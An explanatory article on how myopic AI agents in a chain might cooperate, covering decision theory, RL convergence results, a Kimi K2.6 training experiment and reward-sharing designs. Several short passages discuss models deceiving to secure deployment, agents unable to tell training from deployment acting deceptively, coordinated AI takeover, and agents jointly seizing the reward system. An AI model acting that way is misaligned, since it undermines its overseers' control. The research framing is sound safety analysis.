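Pressing adds 1 in both rows, so an agent that cares only about its own episode would seem bound to press. The argument for refraining goes as follows:

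1. The agent wants as much reward as possible in its own episode and cares about nothing else.
2. Most of that reward depends on whether its predecessor pressed.
3. The agents in the line reason alike, and each of them knows it.
4. If the agent refrains, its predecessor probably refrained for the same reasons. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed.
5. The agent can therefore expect about 0 if it refrains and about −9 if it presses, so it should refrain.

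One sentence in the post has agents who accept this reasoning pressing the button, but the argument implies that they refrain.

Each agent would gain the same 9 from a deal to refrain if and only if its predecessor does. Agents that never meet can't negotiate a deal, but each might work out that the others would accept it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality.

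Setting γ to 0 doesn't block the argument, because the agent refrains for the sake of its own episode and never gives up present reward for future reward. *Non-myopia stories* lists this kind of trade between AI models among six ways short-sighted models could come to act as if they were far-sighted. The button is meant to represent deception, but the benefit in that case is less clear. *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests that it might be existence or deployment, since training could substantially alter a model that failed to deceive.

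### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should treat the likely match with its predecessor as a reason to refrain. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe the two main positions for an AI system that plays the prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy. Under evidential decision theory, an agent compares the rewards it would expect if it learned that it had taken each action. It cooperates because the copy would then probably cooperate too. Under causal decision theory, the dependence of outcomes on actions must be "causal rather than merely evidential" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). The agent therefore counts only what its action would bring about, and its cooperation doesn't cause the copy to cooperate.

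The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You can take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. Before you choose, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects you to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. Taking only the opaque box gives up c = 1,000, and the predictor's earlier choice determines whether you receive b = 1,000,000. The predictor has the same role as the predecessor in a line of agents.

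A causal reasoner accepts that its predecessor probably made the same choice but denies that this should affect its decision. The predecessor has already pressed or refrained, and refraining now lowers the agent's own reward by 1 either way. In its view, an agent that refrains to improve the past mistakes evidence about its predecessor's choice for influence over that choice.

The "smoking lesion" problem supports this reply. In this problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking is therefore evidence of the lesion, so an evidential reasoner should apparently abstain, even though abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer.

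However, each agent in a line of evidential reasoners gets 0, while each agent in a line of causal reasoners gets −9. Causal theorists answer that each member of the second line inherited worse conditions and would have done even worse by refraining. But *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that causal reasoners do worse in many such problems, so they have an incentive to turn themselves into agents that reason differently.

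### How closely the choices have to match

The evidential argument doesn't require identical agents. In the cost-and-benefit model, an agent that cooperates can expect

b · P(predecessor cooperated | agent cooperates) − c

and one that defects can expect

b · P(predecessor cooperated | agent defects)

The first is larger when

P(predecessor cooperated | agent cooperates) − P(predecessor cooperated | agent defects) > c/b

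The left-hand side is how much more likely the predecessor is to have cooperated if the agent cooperates than if it defects. This difference must exceed 0.1 for the button, 0.5 when b = 1 and c = 1/2, and only 0.001 in Newcomb's problem. A Q-learner that can't see its previous action compares the same two averages, which is why it cooperated even with γ = 0.

For a copy that always makes the same choice, the rise is 1. Language models usually choose with some randomness, so two copies given the same prompt have the same probability p of cooperating but may still act differently. One copy's action is then evidence about the other's only because it is evidence about p. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note from August 2026, works out how much evidence it gives. If the agent's beliefs about p have mean μ and variance V, the rise equals

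V / [μ(1 − μ)]

Suppose the agent considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. After seeing itself cooperate, it should put the chance that its copy cooperates at 2/3. After seeing itself defect, it should put it at 1/3. The rise of 1/3 is enough for the button but not for the game with b = 1 and c = 1/2:

| Agent's belief about p | Rise | Choice if c/b = 0.5 | Choice if c/b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
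| Exactly 1/2 | 0 | Defect | Defect |
| All values equally likely | 1/3 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Extreme values likelier (Jeffreys prior) | 1/2 | Indifferent | Cooperate |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The evidential case for cooperation is therefore weaker for a model that knows how often it cooperates. If it had measured its cooperation rate over thousands of trials, it would learn almost nothing from one more choice. A model may not be able to find this rate by introspection, though, just as people would struggle to say how often they play paper in rock-paper-scissors.

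Once an agent has seen what its predecessor did, the evidential argument for not pressing no longer applies. The agent already knows whether it will lose 10, so it can't learn anything about this from its own choice, and an evidential reasoner would press. This limits the argument in a one-way chain, where agents often find out what they have inherited before they act.

Some decision theories avoid this limit. An agent using functional decision theory chooses as if it were setting the output of the reasoning procedure it shares with its copies. An agent using updateless decision theory follows the policy it would have chosen before receiving any information. Either agent could refrain even after seeing its predecessor's action.

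### Uncertainty about one's place in the line

A causal reasoner may also refrain if it doesn't know where it is in the line. In a variant of the button case, pressing takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000 instead of from the next agent. An agent that knows it is at step 5 can press safely. If it thinks it is past step 1,000 with probability q, then by pressing it gains 1 for certain and loses 10 with probability q. It should refrain when q exceeds 1/10, which is again c/b. This conclusion doesn't depend on treating its choice as evidence about anyone else, because an agent past step 1,000 harms itself by pressing.

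A second example has two short-sighted players, Alice and Bob, in a prisoner's dilemma where their actions may be swapped before the payoffs are worked out. Let s be the probability of a swap. If Alice cooperates, she pays c when no swap occurs, and receives b when a swap makes Bob cooperate in her place. Cooperating therefore changes her expected payoff by

sb − (1 − s)c

which is positive when s/(1 − s) > c/b. At s = 1/2, the left-hand side is 1, so Alice should cooperate in any game where b is larger than c. The example in *Open Problems with Myopia* uses somewhat different payoffs but has the same result.

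The post compares this to the veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose rules for a society without knowing their own position in it. Conitzer and Oesterheld likewise observe that an AI agent surrounded by copies may not know which copy it is, and that this can help the copies cooperate. The uncertainty is a danger for designers who want an agent to ignore later episodes. An agent that can't tell training from deployment might behave deceptively because deployment would bring a large enough benefit.

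### A button that rewards the predecessor

In the other variant, an agent can benefit its predecessor. It has two buttons: STOP, which gives it +1 and ends the environment, and DEFERENCE, which gives it -1 and the previous episode's agent +10. An agent that knows it exists seems better off pressing STOP.

But the earlier agent might decide whether its successor will exist, and might first simulate the successor to see which button it would press. The successor can't rule out being in that simulation, where pressing DEFERENCE would make its real existence more likely. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls this a counterfactual mugging, after a puzzle in which a predictor asks you for money. In other circumstances, the predictor would have paid you a larger sum if it had expected you to hand over the money when asked. The earlier agent may not need a simulation if it can predict its successor's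 choice by reasoning.

The rewards in the example don't quite support this conclusion. An agent that exists and defers gets −1, so it would need some other reason to value existence. A deployed AI system could have such a reason if it had goals that it could pursue only while running. It might then defer to the values of earlier versions, especially if it gave up little by deferring partially.

To prevent all this, the post proposes looking for a "dumb decision theory". An agent using it would defect against copies of itself, take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, refuse counterfactual muggings and always assume that it knows who it is. It would also never change itself to reason differently or build a successor that does. Causal decision theory meets most of these requirements but fails the last, because causal reasoners have an incentive to change how they reason. A commenter doubted that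 designers could shape an AI system's beliefs about its own situation so precisely, and thought this might be about as hard as aligning the system.

### What value-based learners converge to

Reinforcement learning can produce agents that act as causal or evidential decision theory recommends, without teaching them either theory. Which theory their choices match depends largely on whether training evaluates single actions or whole policies.

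Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied environments that respond to an agent's policy as well as to its actions. In one of their examples, a self-driving car randomly drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others. Careful driving may look better because it causes fewer accidents. But once other drivers know that this type of car is always careful, they cut in front of it more often. This drawback does not show up in the experiment because other drivers don't know which style the car is using that day.

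In their version of Newcomb's problem, if the policy takes one box with probability p, the expected reward is 10p for taking one box and 10p + 5 for taking both. For any p, taking both gives 5 more, but the policy's average reward is 5 + 5p, which is highest when it always takes one box. Apart from a constant, these rewards are the same as in a line of agents with b = 10 and c = 5 that all use the same policy.

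Bell and colleagues proved that a learner that estimates the value of each action can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if, when the agent follows it, no other action has a higher expected reward than the ones it takes. Always taking one box is not ratifiable, because an agent with that policy would get 15 instead of 10 if it took both. The only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, which earns half as much as always taking one. When the other player in a symmetric game uses the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium when both players use them, so the only ratifiable policy in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect.

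The theorem assumes that the learner tries every action infinitely often, that its estimates become accurate and that it ends up almost always choosing the action with the highest estimate. A learner that stops exploring could settle on taking one box because it would never find out what taking both is worth. The theorem also doesn't cover a learner that never settles, so it is compatible with a short-sighted Q-learner that cooperates most of the time while its preferred action keeps changing.

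Ratifiable policies are sometimes the best ones. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death waits in the one where he expects to find the traveller. Choosing each city with equal probability is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. But a learner that always picks the action with the highest estimated value, except when it occasionally explores, can never settle on this policy. In a slightly altered version, learners that gradually made their choices less random reliably found the best policy if they did so slowly enough.

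The result is different when a learner assigns values directly to policies. As Bell and colleagues note, earlier studies usually found that such learners adopt the available policy with the highest evidential expected value. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a related approach in which an agent evaluates policies in simple Newcomb-like problems by their worst-case expected reward.

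Earlier experiments seem to conflict with the theorem. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, reported that unmodified reinforcement learning reached the solution with the highest expected utility in both Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The way they posed the problems may explain the difference. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the agent's action with fixed accuracy. The reward then depends on the action as it does in an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, so a standard learner will discover that taking one box pays more. Bell and colleagues used a predictor that knows only the probability of each action, which they considered more realistic for AI systems because these can randomise their actions.

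### A language model in twin prisoner's dilemmas

Bell and colleagues' theorem covers learners that estimate action values. They left policy-gradient methods, which developers usually use to train language models, for later work. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* tested one such method on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers wanted to know whether the training would change the model's opinions about decision theory as well as its play.

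In each game, Kimi K2.6 faced another instance of itself with the same prompt. Each instance could give up 1 point to give the other 2, so b = 2 and c = 1. Mutual cooperation gave each instance 1 point and mutual defection gave 0, while a lone defector received 2 points (10 in some games) and its partner lost 1. The 32 prompts avoided words such as "cooperate" and "prisoner", but Kimi still reliably recognised the underlying game. In one prompt, two market vendors each had to decide whether to keep to the standard price or undercut the other. Before training, Kimi alternated between the two arguments in its written reasoning for this prompt, then chose to cooperate on the grounds that the other vendor would reason identically.

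At every training step, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt. They gave each answer the average score it would earn against the other 15, then made answers above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

This procedure favours defection whatever the mix of answers. Suppose k of n answers cooperate. A defector receives 2 from each of the k cooperators, so its average score is

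2k / (n − 1)

A cooperator receives 1 from each of the other k − 1 cooperators and loses 1 to each of the n − k defectors, for an average of

(2k − n − 1) / (n − 1)

The defector's lead is therefore (n + 1)/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on k. With n = 16, the lead is 17/15. If half the answers cooperate, defectors score 16/15 and cooperators −1/15. For a cost c and benefit b, the lead is c + b/(n − 1). The b/(n − 1) term arises because an answer never plays against itself, so a cooperator has one fewer cooperative partner than a defector. This term shrinks as the group grows, so the lead approaches c. If all 16 answers make the same choice, they all score the same and the step has no effect.

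Training ran for 70 steps, by which point the model's behaviour had settled. The researchers then asked the model 1,000 times which decision theory was correct, and it named causal decision theory 3.4 times as often as before training. They also used DTBench, a collection of questions about decision theory, 130 of which ask for an opinion. On 24 questions, the model switched from an answer that only evidential theorists would give to one that only causal theorists would give, and on 2 it switched the other way. Only 3 of the 24 were prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor and 8 involved several parties, so the change extended well beyond the game used in training.

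The model's answers after training depended on how the researchers asked. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 samples. But when they asked whether LessWrong, an online forum whose members mostly favour cooperation in such cases, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it answered no in all 20 samples before training and all 20 after. A commenter doubted that a language model has a single opinion on such a question, since its answers may reflect a prediction of what the user wants to hear.

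The researchers designed the experiment to make the effect easy to observe and had no estimate of its size in commercial training. Developers are unlikely to train models on games so much like a philosophical puzzle. In more ordinary tasks with several agents, the pressure towards causal reasoning may be much weaker, and training aimed at other attitudes might cancel it. However, commercial training could involve far more than 70 steps.

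Released models have mostly moved in the opposite direction. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports that more capable models were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem in a 2024 study, and that every model in a 2025 test took one box. A developer of DTBench suggested that AI companies have not yet done much of the training that would reverse this trend.

It is unclear whether they should want to. Causal reasoners might find it harder to coordinate a takeover, which is an advantage if some models have dangerous goals. But they might get into damaging conflicts with other AI agents inside the same company, or miss good outcomes that depend on cooperation.

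### Which rewards the policy gets credit for

Kimi's training lowered the average reward of the policy it was improving. If each copy cooperates with probability p, it loses p on average and gains 2p, so its expected reward is p. As p fell towards 0, so did the reward. One commenter took this as a sign that the algorithm was badly broken. The reply was that standard methods improve a policy against fixed opponents, and the trained policy would earn more than the original against the same opponent.

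The difference comes from how training treats the second copy. Let p be one copy's probability of cooperating and q the other's. The first copy's expected reward is

2q − p

If training treats q as fixed, the expected reward has slope −1 in p, and the policy moves towards defection. But the copies share a policy, so changing p changes q by the same amount. Setting q = p gives an expected reward of p, and following its slope of +1 leads to cooperation. In general, the slope is −c when q is fixed and b − c when q = p.

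Training can follow the second slope if it credits each action with both copies' rewards. A cooperative action then counts as a loss of 1 and a gain of 2. The same applies to a single policy that fills every place in a one-way chain, where the average reward per step is (b − c)p. Training there leads to defection if each action is credited only with the agent's own reward, and to cooperation if the successor's reward is added.

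One reply to the Kimi experiment suggests that AI companies probably already reward teams of agents jointly. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as all the actions that share a reward, even in separate transcripts. Crediting both copies with their joint reward therefore puts them in the same episode.

Training methods that score whole policies, such as population-based training, have a similar effect. Evolution strategies, another training method, make small random changes to a network's weights and favour the changes that score well. If both copies of the network receive the same change, a change that makes them more cooperative raises their score. But if each copy receives its own change, the more cooperative copy gives up more reward and gets nothing extra in return.

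The person or model that assigns the reward may also use evidential reasoning. Oesterheld (2019) analysed agents that try to maximise a score from an overseer, and found that their behaviour can depend on the overseer's decision theory as well as their own. An overseer that scores an action before finding out what the predecessor did may treat cooperation as evidence that the predecessor cooperated too, and therefore score it higher than defection. A learner with γ = 0 would then learn to cooperate without considering its similarity to its predecessor.

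Training on individual rewards doesn't reliably prevent unwanted cooperation. Redwood Research considers a group of actions that jointly seize control of the system that assigns rewards. A causal reasoner that ended up in control would have no reason to reward the earlier actions that helped it. But rewarding them would require almost no sacrifice (in the model, c/b is close to 0), so even a slight concern for them could be enough.

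### Cooperation based on visible similarity

Agents that can observe how alike they are have a causal reason to cooperate. In the extreme case, each can read the other's program. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two players who both submit it are in equilibrium, because either would lose the other's cooperation by submitting anything else. But cooperation fails if their programs differ by even a single character.

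In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues gave agents only one piece of information about each other, a number that measures how different their policies are. Each player picks a threshold and submits a policy that cooperates if the number is at or below the threshold. In the simplest example, an agent sees the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

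If both thresholds are 1, the number never exceeds either of them and both agents always cooperate. Suppose Player 1 lowers its threshold by a small amount x. The number now lies between x and 1 + x, and Player 1 defects whenever it is above 1 − x, which happens with probability 2x. Player 2 still has a threshold of 1, so it defects with probability x. Player 1 saves 2xc and loses xb, and the change doesn't pay as long as

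c/b ≤ 1/2

When one agent cooperates less, the other's cooperation falls by half as much, and this ratio of 1/2 has to be at least c/b. Unlike in the button case, choosing a less cooperative policy causes the other agent to cooperate less, so causal and evidential reasoners can agree on what to do.

The same study proved a folk theorem for this setting. With a suitable measure of difference, equilibria can produce any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff it could guarantee itself. Under some natural conditions on the measure, the best equilibrium of a symmetric game like this one gives both players the same payoff, which avoids disputes over who should gain more.

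Learners have trouble finding these equilibria. The researchers trained pairs of neural networks in turns, each learning its best response while the other stayed fixed. The game was a complex prisoner's dilemma with b = 5 and c = 1, in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −5. None of the 26 pairs that started from random networks learned to cooperate, and their average score was −5.26. Cooperating only with similar opponents improves a network's score only if its opponent already does the same, which random networks don't do.

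In another 28 pairs, each network was first pretrained to do well against both an exact copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. This taught the networks to cooperate when the difference was small and to defect when it was large. The pairs cooperated almost fully after pretraining but quickly lost part of that cooperation once they began training against each other. After this training, 26 of the 28 pairs still cooperated to some extent, and the average score across all 28 was about −2.77.

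Both agents in these experiments observe their similarity before they act. In a one-way chain, agent t can benefit only if agent t − 1 responds to how similar agent t will be, but agent t may not exist yet when agent t − 1 acts. The researchers conjecture that agents could also cooperate if they learned that similar training procedures produced their policies. A predecessor could know this in advance if the developer had committed to training its successor the same way.

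## Reward design: giving an agent a stake in its successors

A developer who controls training can add part of the successor's reward to the agent's own. This gives any reward-seeking agent a reason to help its successor, even if the two agents don't resemble each other.

### How large the stake has to be

Suppose training gives agent t its own reward plus w times the reward of agent t + 1:

rₜ + w·rₜ₊₁ = b·aₜ₋₁ + (wb − c)·aₜ − wc·aₜ₊₁

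Agent t controls only aₜ. If its successor acts the same way whatever agent t does, cooperating pays when

w > c/b

With b = 1 and c = 1/2, the agent has to value its successor's reward more than half as much as its own. The weight w plays the same role as the discount factor γ does for a single learner that later benefits from its own help.

The stake could also cover every later agent. This changes nothing in the simplest case, because agent t's action affects only agent t + 1, but it matters once successors respond to what they inherit. Let m be how much more likely each agent is to cooperate if its predecessor did. The table gives the smallest sufficient w in a long line with b = 1 and c = 1/2.

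| Agent t has a stake in | Successors don't respond (m = 0) | Successors partly copy (m = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| The next agent's reward | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| The next agent's full score, including that agent's own stake | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Every later agent's reward, equally | 1/2 | 1/3 |

An agent with a stake only in its immediate successor counts the reward that successor loses by helping, but not what the next agent gains. Copying therefore makes helping less attractive, and the condition for helping becomes w > c/(b − mc). An agent with an equal stake in all later agents counts both the losses and the gains, so it has an extra reason to start a run of cooperation. If each agent instead has a stake in its successor's full score, including that successor's own stake, the weights on later rewards are w, w², w³ and so on. This is the return of a single learner with γ = w, and the threshold for helping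 stays at w = c/b however much successors copy.

A wider stake also matters when the benefit lasts for more than one step. In the Intergenerational Goods Game, a group gave up 50 units so that later groups, if they showed the same restraint, could expect to take 200 in total. The next group could expect only 40 of those units, so even a full stake in that group (w = 1) wouldn't justify the sacrifice. With a stake in all later groups, any w above 1/4 is enough.

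### Hamilton's rule

Biologists call the condition wb > c Hamilton's rule, after William Hamilton, who published it in 1964. In its original form, b and c are gains and losses in reproduction, and w is the relatedness of two organisms, which *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes as the probability that they share the same genes. A gene for helping can spread if the helper's relatives gain enough, because some of them carry the gene too.

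Natural selection can favour such a gene without any organism caring about its relatives. A reward designer has to build concern for other agents into the reward directly, but can choose how strong it is and which agents it covers. *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (2026) notes that relatedness between robots could reflect shared objectives or how much one robot's task matters to the team.

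Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) followed the biology more closely in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*. They gave each agent an artificial genotype, a short list of numbers, and measured the relatedness h of two agents as the fraction of positions at which their lists match. Lists of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 0 give h = 3/4. Each agent's reward was its own payoff plus h times the other player's. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b, so it increases the agent's reward when h > c/b.

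One experiment used 64 Q-learners, one for each possible genotype of six genes with two variants each. They all played each other, and each could recognise its opponents but not see their genes. Although the learners ignored future rewards (γ = 0), they learned to cooperate with opponents whose relatedness was above c/b and to defect against the rest, as Hamilton's rule predicts. At c/b = 1/2, the rule means cooperating with opponents that share at least four of the six genes. With only their own payoffs as reward, the learners always defected.

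In another experiment, agents could not recognise their opponents. They were divided into eight communities of eight. All agents in a community shared one genotype, and they had more connections inside their community than outside it. Cooperation was more common when fewer connections crossed between communities and when b/c was higher. An agent that uses a single policy for all opponents responds to its average relatedness to the agents it meets, so meeting more agents that are less related to it weakens its incentive to cooperate.

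In a line of agents whose genotypes change slowly, only the relatedness of neighbours would matter. If each successor differs from its predecessor in one gene out of six, h is 5/6 at every link, and every agent has a reason to help when c/b = 1/2, even though agent 1 and agent 7 might have no genes in common.

### Sharing rewards

The simplest way to give agents a stake in their successors is to give every agent the team's total or average reward. The weight on everyone else's reward is then 1, which is enough whenever b > c. Such group rewards are also one suggested explanation for sacrifices by language-model agents.

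A team can also share only part of its rewards. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) calculates the smallest share that makes cooperation rational, both when agents share equally and when each may choose how much to give to whom. The difference can be large in a one-way chain. Suppose each of n agents keeps a share s of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others. Its weight on any one of them, relative to its own reward, is

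w = (1 − s) / [(n − 1)s]

For ten agents with b = 1 and c = 1/2, w exceeds 1/2 only if each agent keeps less than 18% of its rewards. The agents have to give away so much because each can affect only one of the nine others. If each agent instead shares only with its predecessor, w is (1 − s)/s, where s is the share it keeps, and it can keep almost two-thirds.

A designer who wants agents to ignore their successors has to keep w below c/b, and even modest reward sharing can push w above that. If ten agents each keep half of their reward and split the rest equally among the others, they give each other a weight of 1/9. They would still defect when c/b is 1/2, but they would cooperate by not pressing the button in *Open Problems with Myopia*, where c/b is 1/10.

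Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured how much reward sharing learners need in games where cooperation takes many actions. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which regrow more slowly as fewer remain and never regrow in a stripped patch. Clean Up also has seven agents picking apples, but the apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to clean a river, and cleaning earns no reward. The researchers first trained each agent on its own reward, then increased sharing in stages, so the agents had to unlearn selfish habits. The table shows the average total reward over five runs.

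| Share kept | Weight on each other agent | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1/3 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 2/5 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 1/2 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 3/5 | 524 | 4,289 |

The smallest weight that did about as well as the best one was 2/5 in Commons Harvest and 1/2 in Clean Up, whereas under a full team reward each agent would keep only 1/7 (0.14) of its own reward. The partial shares also gave better results than the team reward when Willis and colleagues trained new groups without the gradual stages. They suggest that agents learn more easily when their own actions have a larger effect on their reward. The thresholds are approximate because each setting had only five runs.

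In Clean Up, one agent ended up cleaning full-time and picking no apples. Its reward came from its share of the others' rewards. A system that evaluated agents only by the apples they picked themselves would have replaced it.

### Payments between agents

Under fixed sharing, an agent gives the same percentage whether or not anyone has helped it. A payment can instead depend on what the other agent did. In a one-way chain, agent t + 1 could pay its predecessor x for helping. The predecessor gains from helping if x > c, and the successor still gains if x < b, so any payment between c and b benefits both.

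Transferring reward back along a chain of agents has two practical difficulties. A successor has no selfish reason to give up reward for help it has already received, so the designer has to enforce the transfer. The successor's reward may also arrive after its predecessor has finished training, in which case someone has to delay the predecessor's last update.

A fixed payment can stop working when the rewards around it change. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) analysed MATE, a method in which agents send each other tokens of a set value. In the cost-and-benefit model, a token must be worth at least c to make cooperation dominant. A token worth 1 is enough when c = 1/2. If every reward grows tenfold, c becomes 5 and the token is too small, although c/b hasn't changed.

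Their alternative, DRIVE, calculates the size of each transfer from the agents' rewards. An agent that did at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average minus that reward. The sender adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it. Suppose one agent repeatedly defects against a cooperator, with b = 1 and c = 1/2. The defector sends 1, and the cooperator, whose average is −1/2, replies with −3/2. The exchange swaps their payoffs, leaving the defector with −1/2 and the cooperator with 1, so cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does. If all rewards grow tenfold, so do the transfers.

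Altmann and colleagues compared the methods in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a coin-collecting game for two or four agents, and a harvest game for twelve, with 20 runs each. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE reached similar levels of cooperation in the coin and harvest games. The researchers then made the rewards grow steadily, grow in steps, shrink or fluctuate. DRIVE agents kept cooperating, apart from brief dips when fluctuating rewards came close to zero. Cooperation among MATE agents fell in every case except the harvest game with steadily growing rewards, sometimes below that of learners without payments.

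The comparison with inequity aversion, the dislike of unequal outcomes that Hughes and colleagues gave their agents, is less informative. Altmann and colleagues set the penalty for being ahead at 0.05 per unit of advantage, but it would have to be at least 1/3 to cancel the gain from defecting against a cooperator in their prisoner's dilemma.

DRIVE depends on honest reports. An agent that exaggerates how badly it is doing can impose an undeserved penalty on a neighbour. The designs therefore differ in what they ask of the designer as well as in how much they transfer:

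| Design | When helping pays (ten agents, b = 1, c = 1/2) | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | Always | A measure of the team's total result |
| Equal partial sharing | Agents keep under 18% | Each agent's reward and a suitable share |
| Sharing with the predecessor | Agents keep under 67% | Knowledge of who helps whom |
| Fixed payment for help | Payment above 1/2 | A way to detect help, and the size of c |
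| Reward by relatedness | Relatedness above 1/2 | A measure of similarity and access to others' rewards |
| Adaptive payment (DRIVE) | Always, in a two-player game | Honest reports and contact between the agents |

### Letting evolution choose the stake

In earlier work, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) used an outer loop to set w instead of choosing it by hand. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, they trained a population of 50 agents in groups of five on early versions of the apple games. Besides apples, each agent received an internal reward from a tiny neural network whose input was how well every player had done recently. Reinforcement learning trained the agents' behaviour, while population-based training slowly changed the reward networks.

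The outcome depended on how the outer loop scored those reward networks. When each agent had its own network and selection favoured agents with high individual rewards, randomly formed groups did no better in the cleaning game than groups without internal rewards, which earned about 0. They did only moderately better in the harvest game. In another version, all five players used the same reward network, and selection scored it by the group's total reward. These groups did about as well as agents with Hughes and colleagues' hand-designed inequity aversion.

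The cost-and-benefit model offers a possible explanation. An agent with a large w gives up c so that others gain b, so it ranks below its groupmates when selection compares individual rewards. Selection then removes the stake that makes cooperation possible. If selection compares group totals, it favours a reward network with w above c/b, because its groups earn b − c for each act of help. The outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' test favoured cooperation even though it ranked individuals, but in that test each learner inherited the benefit of its own help.

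Individual selection also worked when the researchers grouped agents by how cooperative they had recently been, so that cooperators mostly benefited each other. Grouping brought no improvement without the internal rewards. It also required a reliable measure of cooperativeness, which designers often lack.

The evolved networks differed between the games. In the cleaning game, agents only needed to find other players' rewards rewarding. The harvest game produced two strong internal signals of opposite sign, perhaps because agents also had to react to players who picked too much. A single weight w may therefore be too simple for some tasks.

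### One key for two doors

A large enough stake in its successors makes cooperation worthwhile for an agent, but the agent still has to learn this from experience. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) introduces a task that isolates this problem. The task is named after Manitokan, effigies where Indigenous people of the North American plains left goods for later travellers.

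Two agents move around a small grid. Each has its own locked door, but there is only one key. An agent that opens its door gets an individual reward at once. When both doors are open, each agent also gets a collective reward equal to the sum of the individual rewards, and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode lasts 150 steps. To earn the collective reward, the first agent to use the key has to drop it so the other can pick it up.

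This task is a two-agent line with almost no temptation to defect. An agent has no use for the key once its door is open, so c is close to 0. The agents share the collective reward, so the first also has a large stake in the second's success. Failure must therefore come mainly from credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier action caused a reward.

The agents see only the nine squares around them. An agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other agent has already used it, so Malenfant and Richards call dropping the key a "hidden gift". The reward for the gift also comes late, and only if the other agent has learned to find the key and open its door.

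The researchers tested nine algorithms:

- **VDN, QMIX and QTRAN** combine the agents' separate value estimates into an estimate for the team.
- **COMA** compares an agent's action with the alternatives while holding the other agent's action fixed.
- **MAPPO and IPPO** are versions of a common policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. MAPPO uses a shared value estimate.
- **MAVEN** adds more systematic exploration, and **SAF** adds communication.
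- A plain **actor-critic policy gradient** trains each agent separately.

Each of the nine algorithms had ten training runs of 10,000 episodes in 32 parallel environments, and its agents could remember past observations. All nine ended with a lower collective success rate than agents that acted at random. Random agents sometimes drop the key by accident, whereas most of the algorithms for teams taught their agents almost never to drop it. MAPPO, IPPO and SAF agents still learned the individual part of the task, which was to open their own doors.

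Telling each agent whether its door was open and whether it held the key didn't help. Telling it which action it had just taken helped only the plain policy-gradient agents, which then succeeded far more often than random ones. When the collective reward arrives, an agent with this information can still have a record in memory that it dropped the key. Giving agents their last eight actions worked about as well as giving them only the last one, but shuffling the eight brought success close to zero.

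The same agents also depended on a fixed order of moves. Success fell sharply when the researchers alternated the first mover between episodes, and it almost disappeared when they picked the first mover at random. Developers who train a line of agents whose positions change might face a similar problem.

Even the successful agents were erratic. The value of leaving the key depends on how likely the other agent is to use it, which changes as that agent learns. Malenfant and Richards derived a correction to the policy gradient that estimates how the collective reward changes with the other agent's policy. Because the best policy is the same for both agents, they also tried a version that uses only the agent's own policy. After 26,000 episodes, agents with and without a correction had all reached fairly high success rates, but the own-policy version varied least, so the correction made learning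 more reliable but wasn't necessary for success. It requires the designer to know which part of the reward is collective. Its derivation assumes that the episode was successful, so the experiments are better evidence for it than the proof is.

An extra reward for dropping the key after using it sped up learning, but a penalty for holding on to the key led agents to avoid it altogether. Collective success disappeared when agents received only the individual reward, and became much rarer when they received only the collective reward. Agents apparently learn to use the key from the individual reward, and they have to learn this before a gift has any value.

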